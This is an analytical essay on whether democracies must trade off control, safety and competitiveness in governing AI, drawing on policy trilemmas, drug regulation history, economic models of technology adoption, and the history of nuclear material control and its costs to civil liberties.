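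The economist Piergiuseppe Fortunato makes a similar comparison in Social Europe's *Democracy, Control, or Competitiveness* (2026). The three aims he considers are public control of strategic AI infrastructure, democratic accountability, and development fast enough to stay competitive. China gives up accountability, the United States gives up public control, and Europe risks losing its technological relevance. He describes the American arrangement as "mutual capture", in which the state needs a few companies to keep its lead and the companies need its subsidies and protection.

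One of Fortunato's examples complicates his verdict on the United States. He reports that in June 2026 a US Commerce Department directive made the AI company Anthropic suspend worldwide access to its most capable models, which cut off European users overnight. A government that can do this has considerable control over the technology. It may lack a settled and accountable way of using that control, but that is a different problem from the one in his trilemma.

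Neither comparison proves that the three aims exclude one another. Risse says that all three of his conditions can in principle hold together, and that the trilemma is a political condition that could change. His proposed reforms also show no conflict between them. A federal privacy law would not obviously cause the United States to lose its laboratories, and investment in European computing would not require the EU to repeal its rights. He adds that "at most two" is a ceiling. The United States may meet only one of his conditions, because he also sees serious failings in its commitment to rights. Fortunato asks whether the trade-off is inherent in the technology or results from choices about ownership, investment and institutions. He prefers to treat it as a choice, but he does not settle the question.

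At least one historical case suggests that Fortunato's aims can be achieved together. The Apollo programme was under public control, with Congress approving its budget each year, and it put the United States ahead of its main rival. However, Apollo had a single goal and a single customer. A government might find it much harder to direct a technology that companies sell to millions of people for thousands of purposes.

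### Aims that compete without excluding one another

The Collective Intelligence Project, an organisation that develops new ways to make collective decisions about technology, describes the trilemma closest to the choice between catastrophe and control. Its aims are progress, meaning more advanced technology; participation, meaning public input and self-determination; and safety, meaning the avoidance of disproportionate risks. It sees three ways to fail:

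- "Capitalist acceleration" gives up safety for progress. Companies develop technology for profit, and people participate mostly as consumers and investors.
- "Authoritarian technocracy" gives up participation for safety. Only a few trusted bodies may develop advanced technology, and the state uses it for mass monitoring.
- "Shared stagnation" gives up progress for participation. People gain more say over technology but may lose things such as nuclear power and new medicines.

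In each case, the remaining aim survives at a "basic" level. A society therefore gets only one aim in full and a minimum of another, whereas a country facing the exchange-rate trilemma can have two in full. The organisation also gives no reason why the three aims must conflict. It says that opposing camps assume they do, and it proposes a "fourth path" to all three, using tools such as citizens' assemblies, online deliberation and companies with capped returns. In Taiwan, for example, civic technologists used the discussion software Pol.is to find points of broad agreement, which fed into legislation. But the organisation acknowledges that there is little data on many of the mechanisms it proposes.

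Its own examples suggest that participation can sometimes improve safety. It treats China's strict Covid controls as a case of authoritarian technocracy, and notes that they led to protests and then a dramatic reversal. Controls that people reject may not last long enough to protect them. The organisation also overstates Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis by citing it as a call for total global surveillance, when his argument is much more conditional.

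The journalist Sebastian Mallaby describes an American version in *The AI Trilemma + Open-Weight Proliferation + the "Singularity Delusion"*, a June 2026 interview from the Council on Foreign Relations. He argues that policymakers want to stay ahead of China, calm an anxious public and keep innovation alive, and that these goals conflict in some respects. Yet his proposals mostly serve several of them at once. He wants a federal authority to test the most capable models before release, as the Food and Drug Administration tests medicines, and he considers this quite simple because training requires huge, visible clusters of chips. He also supports wage insurance and giving young Americans shares in AI companies, and he sees no downside to either.

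The hardest trade-off Mallaby describes is between two separate aims that his trilemma groups under security: staying ahead of China and keeping AI away from everyone else. Chip export controls may keep the United States ahead of China, but he would relax them a little if China agreed to help limit dangerous open-weight models. Anyone can download and run these models, so their makers cannot switch them off after a criminal gets hold of one.

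Other policy writers think the goals support each other. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Coming AI Backlash* recommends pre-release testing, policies to share the economic gains, and continued American leadership as one programme. It predicts that if the gains go to only a few companies and their investors, political anger will eventually defeat permissive innovation policy. Klaassen and McDonald, in *America is Running the Wrong AI Race*, argue that safety evaluation and worker protections would help the West compete, because people who trust AI are more likely to use it. These are predictions rather than measured effects, but they are about as well supported as the claim that the goals conflict. Arnal (2026), in *Contestability, innovation, security*, tries to resolve a trilemma about connecting digital platforms, although a trilemma in the strict sense cannot be resolved.

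In *The politics of technology in the Anthropocene*, the political theorist Manuel Arias-Maldonado makes a stronger argument, but it supports a dilemma rather than a trilemma. He lists the three aims as efficiency, democracy and social consensus in his summary, and as innovation, political control and social consensus in his main argument. He defines controlling technological change as deciding what kind of innovation to pursue and selecting the results before they reach society. He argues that inventions have too many unpredictable sources for this to work well, and that people often discover the side effects only after a technology has spread. More control therefore means less innovation. But he adds that favouring either one "may or may not" bring consensus, so the conflict is only between control and innovation.

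Arias-Maldonado's argument is about steering technology in general, which is much more ambitious than blocking one known danger. A government can require checks on orders for smallpox DNA without predicting the future of biology. He accepts that states can ban technologies that do undeniable harm and can set safety requirements. In his view, existing democracies take a pragmatic middle approach, encouraging innovation while regulating its effects. That approach is less reassuring for a technology whose first serious accident would be irreversible.

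### Which trilemmas concern state control?

None of the technology trilemmas has been proved in the way the exchange-rate trilemma has. The table sorts them by how well supported they are and how relevant they are to intrusive or total control.

| Source | Three aims | Support for the trilemma | Relevance to state control |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Donovan | Privacy, competition, innovation or efficiency | Argument from stated market conditions | Low: the threat to privacy comes mainly from companies |
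| Brummer and Yadav | Clear rules, market integrity, innovation | Historical pattern with a plausible mechanism | Some: uncertainty may lead to case-by-case permission |
| Risse | Governance reach, technological power, commitment to rights | Observed pattern in three powers | High for reach and rights; technological power also concerns competitiveness |
| Fortunato | Public control, democratic accountability, competitiveness | Observed pattern in three powers | High for control and accountability |
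| Collective Intelligence Project | Progress, participation, safety | Competing aims that rival camps assume to conflict | High: one path leads to mass monitoring |
| Mallaby | Lead over China, public confidence, innovation | Competing aims | Low in the trilemma itself, though he favours compulsory testing |
| Arias-Maldonado | Innovation, political control, social consensus | Argument for a dilemma, with a third aim added | Some: it concerns control of technology, not of people |

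Even the most relevant trilemmas combine things that a democracy may want to separate. The Collective Intelligence Project's "participation" includes both a say in decisions about technology and self-determination in one's own life. A state could restrict work on dangerous pathogens to a few laboratories without monitoring anyone else. Fortunato's "public control" refers to infrastructure such as data centres and advanced models. A government could control these tightly while exerting little control over ordinary people's lives.

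In both comparisons, the EU keeps its commitment to rights or democratic accountability and loses technological power. If that is accurate, democratic control makes a society less competitive, but a free society can accept that loss without accepting total control. However, if the dangerous models come from elsewhere, European rules may protect citizens from their own government and from many products on the European market, but not from an accident in a foreign laboratory.

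### Can a pattern constrain governments without a proof?

None of the three major powers meets all three of Risse's conditions, but this is weak evidence that the conditions exclude one another. If each power had an even chance of meeting each condition, independently of the others, it would have a one in eight chance of meeting all three, and the chance that no power did so would be (7/8)³, or about 67%. If the chance of meeting each condition were two in three, the chance that no power met all three would still be about 35%. These figures are only illustrative, and the real conditions are surely not independent. But with only three cases, an explanation of why a power continues to lack a condition would be better evidence.

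Risse blames corporate lobbying for blocking US federal laws on privacy and data protection for more than two decades, so the companies behind America's technological power are among the main obstacles to governing it. Fortunato adds that democratic states increasingly lack the expertise to govern systems they neither build nor operate. In China, the Communist Party would lose some power if courts could enforce rights against it. Hong Kong had common-law protections and independent judges, but Beijing overrode them when they conflicted with central authority.

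The evidence is thinner for Europe. Fortunato attributes the concentration of AI mainly to a cycle in which data and computing produce better models, which attract users, who supply more data. This would make it hard for a latecomer to catch up under almost any law. Neither writer shows that Europe's rules caused its weakness in AI, so the comparison gives little reason to think that weaker rights would bring it technological power.

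Still, a pattern can constrain governments for as long as it lasts. An elected government has a few years to act, and it gains little from a combination that would take decades to build. Risse notes that platforms became much harder to regulate once they had grown into infrastructure, and he expects the same with AI. Smaller countries have even less choice. They cannot reform China, the United States or the EU, so they have to position themselves among the three as they are. Risse regards this as a genuine trilemma for them.

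Rivalry can have a similar effect on large countries. Mallaby argues that if one laboratory stops, the others will carry on, so only governments can slow the race, and probably only the United States and China together. Each state acting alone might then face a real trade-off between safety and competitiveness, which the two could avoid by agreement. Risse thinks a global moratorium on the most advanced AI would be sensible, but he admits that it is only a wish without a way to achieve it.

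The pattern could also break if models became cheap and widely available. Fortunato expects that America's partnership with a few companies would then break down, and Europe would presumably depend less on foreign suppliers. But many more people would have capable models, and governments could no longer control access through a handful of firms. Democracies might therefore find it easier to stay competitive but harder to ensure safety.

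## How do ordinary regulators control risky technology, and where do they fall short?

Mallaby's proposal to test AI models before release borrows from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US agency that decides which medicines companies may sell. A bad medicine can injure thousands of people before anyone notices. The agency tries to prevent this by supervising manufacturers and hardly monitors patients.

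### Six tools

Standards specify how firms must make or operate something, and the regulator checks that they comply. Product approval goes further by requiring a firm to show evidence of safety before it can sell a product. Under liability law, a person can sue after being harmed, and a court decides who caused the harm and who should pay.

Liability encourages a firm to take care only up to the amount it could pay in damages. Suppose a product has a 1% chance of causing $100 billion of damage, and its maker is worth $5 billion. The expected harm is $1 billion, but the maker's expected loss is only $50 million, so liability gives it no reason to spend more than that on prevention. Compulsory insurance narrows this gap. With $20 billion of cover, the expected payout rises to $200 million, and the insurer will probably want to see the company's precautions before setting a price. However,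 insurers struggle to price a new technology with no history of claims, and they may refuse to cover a disaster that could bankrupt them.

Audits and incident reports supply information that the other tools need. An auditor compares a firm's records and practices with a rule, or with the firm's own promises. Incident reporting rules require firms to disclose failures, ideally including those that hurt nobody. Civil aviation tracks such failures carefully, and the law review article *Social Control of Technological Risks* reports that fatal accidents in the industry have been declining for decades.

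| Tool | What someone needs to know | Whom the tool watches |
|---|---|---|
| Standards | Which practices are safe, and whether firms follow them | Manufacturers and operators |
| Product approval | Test results for each product before sale | Applicants and the people who run their tests |
| Liability | Who caused an injury, and how | Nobody in advance, then the parties to a lawsuit |
| Compulsory insurance | For the regulator, whether a firm has cover; for the insurer, the likelihood and size of a loss | Firms, mostly through their insurers |
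| Audits | Whether records match practice | Firms, and sometimes their auditors |
| Incident reporting | What went wrong, including near misses | Firms and operators |

None of these tools requires the state to keep records on every citizen, but all of them work best when there is a firm to inspect, insure or sue.

### Drug approval before and after 1962

In 1937, an American company sold sulfanilamide, a useful drug against infections, dissolved in a chemical relative of antifreeze. The law did not require safety tests, and the company had tested the mixture for taste and colour but not for safety. Reports of deaths arrived within days, as FDA historian John Swann recounts in the agency's *50th Anniversary of the Kefauver-Harris Drug Amendments of 1962*. A 1938 law required companies to prove that a drug was safe before selling it, but they could go ahead if the FDA did not act on their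 application within 60 days.

In September 1960, the FDA received an application to sell thalidomide, a sedative that some women abroad took for morning sickness. Frances Kelsey, the medical officer in charge, thought the evidence read more like testimonials than clinical research. She returned the application within the 60-day review period and kept asking for more data. The company complained to her superiors, but they supported her. In late 1961, doctors in Germany and Australia linked the drug to severe limb defects in babies. Swann puts the worldwide total at 8,000 to 10,000 cases, with about 17 in the United States.

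About ten of the American cases came from the company's own "investigation" of the drug. The FDA had assumed that the investigation involved a few dozen clinicians, but over 1,000 doctors had received thalidomide and given it to 15,000 to 20,000 patients. The 1938 law kept the drug out of pharmacies but did not control the trials.

After the scandal, the U.S. Congress passed the *Drug Amendments of 1962*, which controlled a drug at each stage:

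- Before human trials, the FDA could demand reports of animal tests. Investigators had to supervise the patients who received the drug and, with some exceptions, obtain their consent.
- Before sale, the company needed actual approval, and silence from the agency no longer counted. It had to supply "substantial evidence" from well-controlled studies that the drug did what the label claimed.
- During manufacture, it had to follow current good manufacturing practice.
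- After approval, it had to keep records and report on experience with the drug. The government could withdraw approval, or suspend it at once if there was an imminent hazard to public health.

A company could appeal a refusal or withdrawal in federal court. Some also challenged the law's scope. One firm lost its approvals after giving the FDA no well-controlled studies of its citrus-based products, and it argued that the law exempted the products. The case reached the U.S. Supreme Court in 1973.

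The law put these duties on manufacturers, trial sponsors and investigators. It mentions patients mainly as people whose consent to experiments is required and whose side effects matter. But officials may see and copy the required records at all reasonable times, and the FDA's *Kefauver-Harris Amendments Revolutionized Drug Development* adds that the reform mandated regular factory inspections. Such access on demand is intrusive, so even drug regulation goes slightly too far on a strict reading of the question, though it does well on a looser one because it largely reaches only companies and their researchers.

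### What the reform cost

Companies introduced an average of 42 new chemical entities a year in the United States from 1951 to 1962, before the reform, and 16 a year from 1963 to 1970. Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, attributed a marked reduction in innovation to the cost of complying with the new rules. He estimated that patients lost far more from the absence of effective new drugs than they saved by not buying useless ones, with a net loss equivalent to a 5–10% tax on all drug purchases.

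Other economists have proposed additional explanations for the decline, so the reform may not have caused all of it. Peltzman's comparison is also mainly about the requirement to prove effectiveness, whereas Kelsey stopped thalidomide under the older requirement to prove safety. A country could therefore keep the safety check and require less proof of effectiveness, although patients who take a useless drug may miss a better one.

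More recent evidence also suggests that delaying approval is harmful. *Peltzman Revisited* finds that lower barriers to generic drugs after 2017 brought more competition and lower prices, and that the accelerated approval of vaccines in 2020 had "unprecedented net benefits". These results support faster approval in some cases, but they do not show that companies would have produced good evidence without being required to.

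### A model of gradual adoption

A drug trial exposes a small number of people to a drug's risks before millions take it. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, ask whether a whole economy should adopt a new technology in the same gradual way. In their model, each sector uses either an old technology or a new one that improves faster. The new one may turn out to have many harmful uses (a "disaster"). If it does, the sectors that have adopted it suffer damage in proportion to its capabilities, and some cannot switch back.

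Nobody knows at first whether a disaster will come. If μ is the probability that it will, and λ is the yearly rate at which it would then arrive, each quiet year is good news and μ falls:

dμ/dt = −λμ(1 − μ)

Acemoglu and Lensman's example starts with a 20% probability that a technology will lead to disaster. If it will, the average wait is 20 years. The probability falls to about 8% after 20 years without a disaster and to about 3% after 40.

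A sector should adopt the new technology when this year's gain exceeds the expected loss:

B − A > μλη × [A/(r − a) + (D − B)/(r − b)]

Here A is the sector's yearly output with the old technology and grows at rate a, while B is its yearly output with the new one and grows at rate b. D is the yearly damage after a disaster, r is the rate at which society discounts the future, and η is the chance that the sector cannot switch back. The first term in the brackets is the value of the old output that the sector loses if it cannot switch back. The second is the value of the future damage beyond what the new technology produces.

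In the example, damage ranges from one to five times output, half the adopting sectors cannot switch back, r is 4% and a is 2%. If the new technology grows at 2.6%, under the formula about 3% of sectors use it after twenty years, 29% after thirty and 78% after forty. If it grows at 3.8%, full adoption takes almost sixty years. Faster growth slows adoption because it also increases the damage, and because most of the benefits then come so far in the future that a short delay loses little. In sectors where the damage is smaller than the output, faster growth instead favours earlier adoption.

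In this model, private firms adopt the technology too early because they bear only part of the damage. A tax tailored to each sector could correct this, but the regulator would need to know how much harm each sector might do. A uniform tax slows adoption without changing which sectors adopt first. That is a problem if the most harmful use is also very profitable, as disinformation might be for a social media platform. In that case, the regulator can improve on an unregulated market by banning the technology in the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen and letting the other sectors decide when to adopt it. Acemoglu and Lensman see this as a foundation for laws that sort uses by risk, such as the European Union's AI Act.

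The model leaves out two of the main reasons to fear having to choose between catastrophe and control. First, it has no attackers, since the disaster arrives at a fixed rate that nobody influences. A real attacker might wait until the technology was powerful enough, so earlier years without a disaster would be much weaker evidence of safety. Second, damage falls only in sectors that have adopted the technology, whereas with Bostrom's "easy nukes" a single user can harm everyone.

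It also has no rival states. One planner decides for the whole economy, loses nothing to competitors by waiting, and faces no danger from a disaster that begins abroad.

Acemoglu and Lensman also assume that society learns at the same speed however many sectors use the technology. They acknowledge that early use might teach people more, or might increase the risk. If people learn mostly through use, a general delay achieves less, and small supervised experiments become more valuable.

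### Collingridge's dilemma

The British scholar David Collingridge argued that a society cannot control a technology early because it does not yet know what harm the technology will do, and cannot control it later because too many people depend on it. Cars illustrate the later problem. *Social Control of Technological Risks* observes that countries put millions of dirty cars on the road before they started cleaning them up.

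They did clean them up, however. The same article argues that industrial democracies have managed many risks better than the dilemma implies. A new machine often does harm in a familiar way, such as through smoke or toxic waste, so regulators can understand the danger without fully understanding the machine. Nuclear power is less predictable, but its risks are concentrated in a small number of plants with competent operators and several layers of safety equipment. According to the article, the only large commercial reactor failure in the United States was at Three Mile Island in 1979, with no projected radiation deaths.

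According to the article, control is harder when the harm works in a new way, when it depends on how people respond to the technology, or when the technology is a broad, loosely defined capability. Advanced AI arguably has all three features. Regulators also had time to catch up with car exhausts because the environment did not collapse first.

Staged rules are a partial answer. Under the 1962 law, regulators learn about a drug at each stage of testing before more people take it, and they can later withdraw approval. The think tank Demos Helsinki similarly recommends "experimental governance", in which developers and public bodies work together from early on and keep testing and revising the rules. Both approaches need a first stage small enough that its failure would be survivable. A limited trial of a chatbot may qualify, but publishing a model that anyone can copy does not, because the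 release cannot be reversed.

### The pacing problem

Even a regulator who understands a technology may act too slowly. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock describe this "pacing problem", in which technology changes faster than the law. They argue that earlier transformative technologies took decades to spread after the first breakthroughs, while advances in AI take months. In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) adds that American agencies have become slower to update their own rules. Making a rule now involves so many procedures and legal risks that agencies often issue informal guidance instead, which is less open to public scrutiny.

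Winter and Bullock would build the capacity to govern now, before anyone knows exactly which rules will be necessary. Another approach is to attach rules to something that changes slowly. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, points out that many legal thresholds for AI models failed to capture "reasoning" models, which rely on much additional training after the initial stage. He would regulate the company instead, including its internal models and safety practices. This makes updating the rules less urgent, though a regulator still has to recognise when a new company reaches the frontier.

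### Capture and private regulators

A regulator can also end up serving the industry it supervises, a problem economists call capture. A rule that keeps out competitors may be worth millions to one firm while costing each consumer a few cents, so the firm has much more reason to lobby than they do. Regulators may also depend on the industry for expertise. Dickinson cites the economist George Stigler, who concluded that industries generally acquire regulation and have it run for their own benefit.

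The thalidomide case shows that firms do not always win. Kelsey's superiors resisted the company. Congress passed the reform unanimously despite the industry's earlier opposition, but only after a scandal. More routine defences include judicial review, published reasons for decisions and outside experts, such as those on the advisory committees that the FDA began to use systematically after 1962.

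Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark propose a larger change in *Regulatory Markets* (2023), which develops the earlier *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020). The government would set the outcomes, such as a required level of road safety, and license several private regulators to achieve them. Companies would have to choose one and pay for its services. The regulators could compete on methods and cost, but any that failed to achieve the outcomes would lose its licence. Competition could produce better technical methods than a slow public agency would, which could also help with the pacing problem.

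Letting companies choose their private regulator could make capture worse, since a company might choose the most lenient one. The model in *Both eyes open* (2023) focuses on the incentives that government gives private regulators, and it assumes that government can force every AI company to use one. Outcomes are also much easier to check for road deaths than for rare catastrophes, because a lax regulator of dangerous AI could have a perfect record until the first disaster.

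Ball's version is voluntary. Government would authorise and oversee private bodies, which would certify developers that met a heightened standard of care. Certified developers would be protected from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. He thinks this is practical because only a few firms build frontier models. But a reckless developer could stay out and accept the risk of lawsuits. Certification would also reduce a developer's legal risk from misuse, a kind of harm that Acemoglu and Lensman's model omits.

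Ball's list of possible safeguards also includes monitoring how people use a model to detect illicit requests. This would have companies watch their customers, whereas drug regulators mostly watch companies. Even if the state never saw the conversations, regulation would reach much further into private life, especially if millions of people used the same few models every day.

### The dispute over early rules for AI

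Dickinson argues that legislators should rarely write special rules for a new technology. He sees a recurring cycle of wonder, fear and legislation, from the printing press to comic books and video games. Early rules, in his view, lock in guesses about the future and protect large companies from smaller rivals. He prefers general laws on injury, contracts, fraud and crime, which courts can apply to new cases, and he cites work on private insurance as an alternative to regulation in some contexts. Gans's model in *Regulating the Direction of Innovation* gives this position some support. In that model, liability after harm outperforms advance restrictions in many scenarios, but the best policy depends heavily on how large the potential harm is compared with the benefits.

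*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) disputes a different argument for regulatory restraint, that a country must give up safety rules to win the AI race. Abiri says this argument depends on three assumptions: that a lead will last, that rules significantly slow innovation, and that racing ahead improves national security. As evidence that a lead may not last, he cites a fall in the performance gap between American and Chinese systems from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. On innovation, he argues that clear rules reduce uncertainty, and cites research on environmental regulation that found generally small effects on competitiveness. On security, he argues that deregulation would spread tools for cyberattacks and biological weapons, and would encourage countries to deploy systems they cannot control.

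Dickinson shows why early rules can do harm, but a court can compensate victims only after an injury, and only if they can identify a defendant who is able to pay. Abiri shows that a temporary lead is a poor reason to abandon safety. His evidence of rapid diffusion also weakens the case for purely national rules, which cannot stop models built abroad. When a country leads by only a few months, even a small delay could end its lead, although Abiri would question how much that lead is worth.

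### When ordinary regulation is enough

Ordinary regulation can be enough when society can correct the harm and trace it to identifiable firms. Society can correct a harm if it survives long enough to stop the sale or change the product, and if doing so prevents most further damage. Not every victim will recover, as thalidomide showed. When a harm can be traced to a firm, regulators can inspect that firm and courts can hold it liable.

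Many uses of AI seem to meet both conditions. If a hiring program discriminates or a medical program gives bad advice, a company can withdraw or fix it, and injured people can sue. Neither condition holds when someone downloads an open-weight model and uses it to make a pathogen. Regulators could identify the company that released the model, but neither a recall nor a fine would contain an outbreak.

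## Did total control of nuclear materials make democracies less free?

A fine or a recall would also come too late if someone stole plutonium and exploded it in a city. In 1946, a year after the atomic bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, the U.S. Congress made the federal government the only legal owner of bomb material, which is about as complete as control of a technology can be. Six western European states later gave ownership of such material to a common European body. These countries went on holding free elections, so nuclear materials are the main test of whether a democracy can control one technology totally and stay free. Critics have argued for decades that this control harmed nuclear workers, scientists and the legislatures that were supposed to decide on war.

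### The American monopoly of 1946

The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* created a five-member civilian Atomic Energy Commission and gave it title to all "fissionable material" in the country, chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium. Existing owners received compensation. Sixty days after the law took effect, possessing the material without the commission's permission became illegal. The commission also owned every plant that could make enough of it for a bomb within a reasonable time.

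The rules were looser for activities further from a bomb. Researchers and hospitals could borrow fissile material in amounts too small for a weapon. Companies needed a licence to trade in mined uranium, but prospectors did not have to report unmined ore. Officials could inspect private land for deposits without the owner's consent, though they had to pay for any damage.

The 1946 law made atomic information secret by default, whereas under most secrecy rules information is public until an official classifies it. The law's category of "restricted data" covered all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissile material, or using it to generate power, unless the commission decided that publication was safe. The law made no exception for ideas that a private scientist worked out alone, and lawyers came to call such information "born secret". Anyone who disclosed restricted data in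 order to injure the United States could face the death penalty if a jury recommended it. Harold Relyea, writing in the *N.Y.U. Review of Law and Social Change* in the early 1980s, traces atomic secrecy to the wartime bomb project, so Congress was partly continuing a military practice in peacetime.

Contractors and licensees also could not give anyone access to restricted data until the FBI had investigated that person's "character, associations, and loyalty". This check went well beyond criminal records and made a person's friends and politics relevant to a job.

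Congress kept some control. The commission had to report on any new commercial use of atomic energy and then wait 90 days before licensing it, which gave legislators time to object. Congress also predicted in the Act's opening section that the law would need revision from time to time.

### What Congress gave back

The first large revision, the *Atomic Energy Act of 1954*, came after eight years and let private companies own and run reactors under licences lasting up to 40 years. The government still owned the fuel inside them and paid the companies a fair price for any plutonium they produced. The act also required the commission to review its secrets continuously and release whatever it could without undue risk. By 1955 it had declassified most of its literature on reactor technology.

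In 1964, the *Private Ownership of Special Nuclear Materials Act* ended the government's automatic ownership of these materials. A company with a licence could now own its nuclear fuel, and from July 1973 power companies could no longer lease it from the commission. But the law kept government control of the possession, use and production of the material, "whether owned by the Government or others".

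| | 1946 | 1954 | 1964 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fissile material | The government owns all of it | The government owns all of it | Companies may own it under licence |
| Power reactors | No private use until the commission has reported to Congress | Companies may own them under licence | No change |
| Nuclear data | Secret unless the commission releases it | Secret, with continuous review for release | No change |
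| Atomic weapons | Government monopoly | Government monopoly | Government monopoly |

Congress moved civil nuclear fuel from total control to intrusive control in 18 years through ordinary legislation. This is good evidence that a democracy can reverse state ownership of a dangerous technology. It is weaker evidence that a democracy can reverse the other powers, such as secrecy about weapons, because electricity companies had a commercial reason to want reactors and fuel, whereas few people with similar influence stood to gain from less secrecy.

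### Community ownership in Europe

The six founders of the European Atomic Energy Community (Euratom) also chose public ownership, and they have never repealed it. Article 86 of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty establishing the European Atomic Energy Community* (2016) makes special fissile materials "the property of the Community". Article 87 gives anyone who lawfully holds the material an "unlimited right of use and consumption", subject to safeguards, health rules and the supply agency's option to buy. The Community keeps an account of the material's value, but the holder bears any gain or loss. A power company can therefore treat the fuel much like its own, though it must account for it.

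The inspectors' powers matter more than the legal title. Article 81 gives them access at all times to all places, data and people dealing with the material, as far as necessary to check that nobody has diverted it from its declared use. If someone refuses them entry, the European Commission asks the president of the EU's Court of Justice for an order, and the president must decide within three days. In an urgent case, the Commission can issue the order itself and seek approval afterwards. If someone breaks the rules, the Commission can issue a warning, withdraw financial help, put a company under outside administration for up to four months, or take the material away. An appeal normally suspends the penalty.

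The treaty sets limits on this intrusive control. Inspectors may use their powers only for the purposes of safeguards, and may question only people whose work involves the material. The treaty also exempts material that a state is processing for defence, or has already processed and placed in a military establishment. Inspectors can therefore track a German power company's fuel, but not the plutonium in a French warhead.

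### Why the control could stay narrow

In *Policing Plutonium*, a Harvard law review article, Ayres (1975) observes that small private groups lack the technology and capital to prepare bomb material from natural ore. Without a civil nuclear industry to steal from, they could not get it at all. The instructions had leaked out over thirty years and shops sold the other components, so the material was the remaining obstacle. A government could keep N, the number of capable people in the earlier formula, very low by guarding a few plants.

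The plutonium in ordinary reactors was also physically hard to steal. A reactor makes plutonium as it burns uranium, but the plutonium stays mixed with waste so radioactive that a thief would need massive lead containers to move it. Once a chemical plant separates the plutonium from the waste, one person can carry enough for a bomb in a light airtight container.

Officials can also weigh the material and compare what enters a plant with what leaves it, but Ayres reports that the commission allowed an error of 0.5% for plutonium. At a plant that handled a tonne, this would be 5 kilograms, roughly enough for a bomb, so an employee might have gradually stolen that much without exceeding the allowed error. Ayres therefore thought any adequate system would have to monitor workers as well as material.

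### The plutonium economy

In the 1970s, several governments planned to separate plutonium on a large scale and use it as reactor fuel, which would have meant moving it by road between reprocessing plants, fuel factories and power stations. A royal commission chaired by the British physicist Brian Flowers (1976) calculated that a kilogram could produce as much energy as 1,700 tonnes of oil, then worth about £80,000, so thieves might want plutonium for money as well as for bombs.

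*Plutonium recycle or civil liberties?* (1974), in the activist magazine Environmental Action, had already argued that its readers could not have both plutonium recycling and civil liberties. Ayres supplied the legal argument. To prevent thefts, he expected the government to vet the industry's employees, place informers in suspect groups and tap telephones. If a theft succeeded, the government might search a whole city house by house, or declare martial law. Judges would be reluctant to block these measures, because a mistaken ruling could lead to thousands of deaths. Since nobody could know who might want plutonium, "everyone would be a potential suspect".

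Ayres conceded that safeguards had existed in the private nuclear industry for two decades without seriously threatening civil liberties. He predicted that liberty would be lost if plutonium became an ordinary fuel, and he asked only that the government weigh this loss before allowing that use. He also doubted that the measures would prevent a disaster, because a determined infiltrator would take care to look innocent.

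The Flowers report reached a similar view from inside the British establishment. It said that an effective security organisation would have to infiltrate dangerous groups, monitor nuclear employees and members of the public, and be able to clear whole areas in an emergency. It mentioned the American physicist Alvin Weinberg's idea of a "nuclear priesthood", a self-perpetuating elite that would guard the material for generations. The commission had found abandoning nuclear power neither wise nor justified, as the environment secretary, Peter Shore, reminded Parliament when the government replied in May 1977 (Hansard, 1977). But it wanted Britain to avoid relying on plutonium if there was a reasonable alternative.

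The journalist Robert Jungk went furthest, arguing in *The Nuclear State* (1977) that nuclear power was incompatible with a free society because its dangers would last so long and would always justify more surveillance. Unlike Ayres, he applied this to the whole industry. The record is against that broader claim, since dozens of democracies have had power or research reactors without becoming police states.

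The more limited warning has been only partly tested, because the large plutonium economy Flowers had in mind did not develop. He was concerned with what might happen "within the next fifty years", a period that has now passed. In April 1977, President Jimmy Carter indefinitely deferred commercial reprocessing in the United States. His successor lifted the restriction, but uranium stayed cheap and no American company built an industry on recycled plutonium. West Germany finished a plutonium-fuelled reactor at Kalkar in the 1980s but never started it. Britain closed its last fast reactor, the type designed to run on plutonium, in 1994.

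France is the main exception. It has recycled plutonium in some of its reactors for decades and regularly moves it by road from the reprocessing plant at La Hague to a fuel factory in the south. It has guarded these convoys without martial law or searches of entire cities, which counts against the idea that any plutonium trade must destroy civil liberties. But a few sites and one closely supervised industry are much easier to protect than the international market that Ayres and Flowers feared.

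Governments also found less drastic ways to search. In the mid-1970s, the United States set up a team that uses radiation detectors in vans and aircraft to look for nuclear devices, so it can cover a district without entering every house. But officials did not limit even this method to specific threats. In 2005, *U.S. News & World Report* revealed that they had monitored radiation at more than a hundred Muslim sites around Washington without warrants.

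### The bugging of Klaus Traube

One of the fears came true almost at once. Klaus Traube, a senior manager in the West German nuclear industry, was responsible for building the reactor at Kalkar. He knew a lawyer with contacts among left-wing militants, and the domestic intelligence agency suspected that Traube might help terrorists. Around New Year 1976, its agents broke into his house and hid a microphone. They found no evidence against him, but the agency had shared its suspicions with his employer, and he lost his job.

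The magazine *Der Spiegel* revealed the operation in February 1977. The interior minister, Werner Maihofer, first defended it, then admitted the suspicion was unfounded. He resigned the following year, after failures in a terrorist kidnapping case damaged him further. Traube became one of the country's best-known critics of nuclear power.

The bugging followed the kind of reasoning Ayres had predicted, in which even a weak suspicion seems to justify breaking the rules if the possible harm is large enough. West Germany was also facing a campaign of left-wing terrorism, and its security services were nervous about much else, so nuclear materials were not the only cause. The press and parliament eventually held the agency to account, which they would not have done under totalitarian control. But by then Traube had lost his career. He was also a prominent man with access to journalists, and an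 ordinary technician in the same position might never have learned why he was dismissed.

### What vetting and secrecy cost

American nuclear workers faced more routine intrusion. At first, the law required background checks for access to secret data. In 1974, Congress extended them to people who handled plutonium and similar materials. Ayres describes a Kerr-McGee fuel plant in Oklahoma where workers had to take lie detector tests. The questions covered union membership, contact with reporters, and affairs with colleagues. Workers who refused were moved to menial jobs. Most of these questions seem unlikely to identify a thief, but they could easily discourage a worker from reporting a safety problem.

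Vetting also harmed people at the top of the profession. In 1954, the Atomic Energy Commission withdrew the security clearance of J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that built the first bombs. It cited his character and his associations with communists, most of which the government had known about for years. He had also opposed a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. The US energy secretary voided the decision in 2022, 55 years after Oppenheimer's death.

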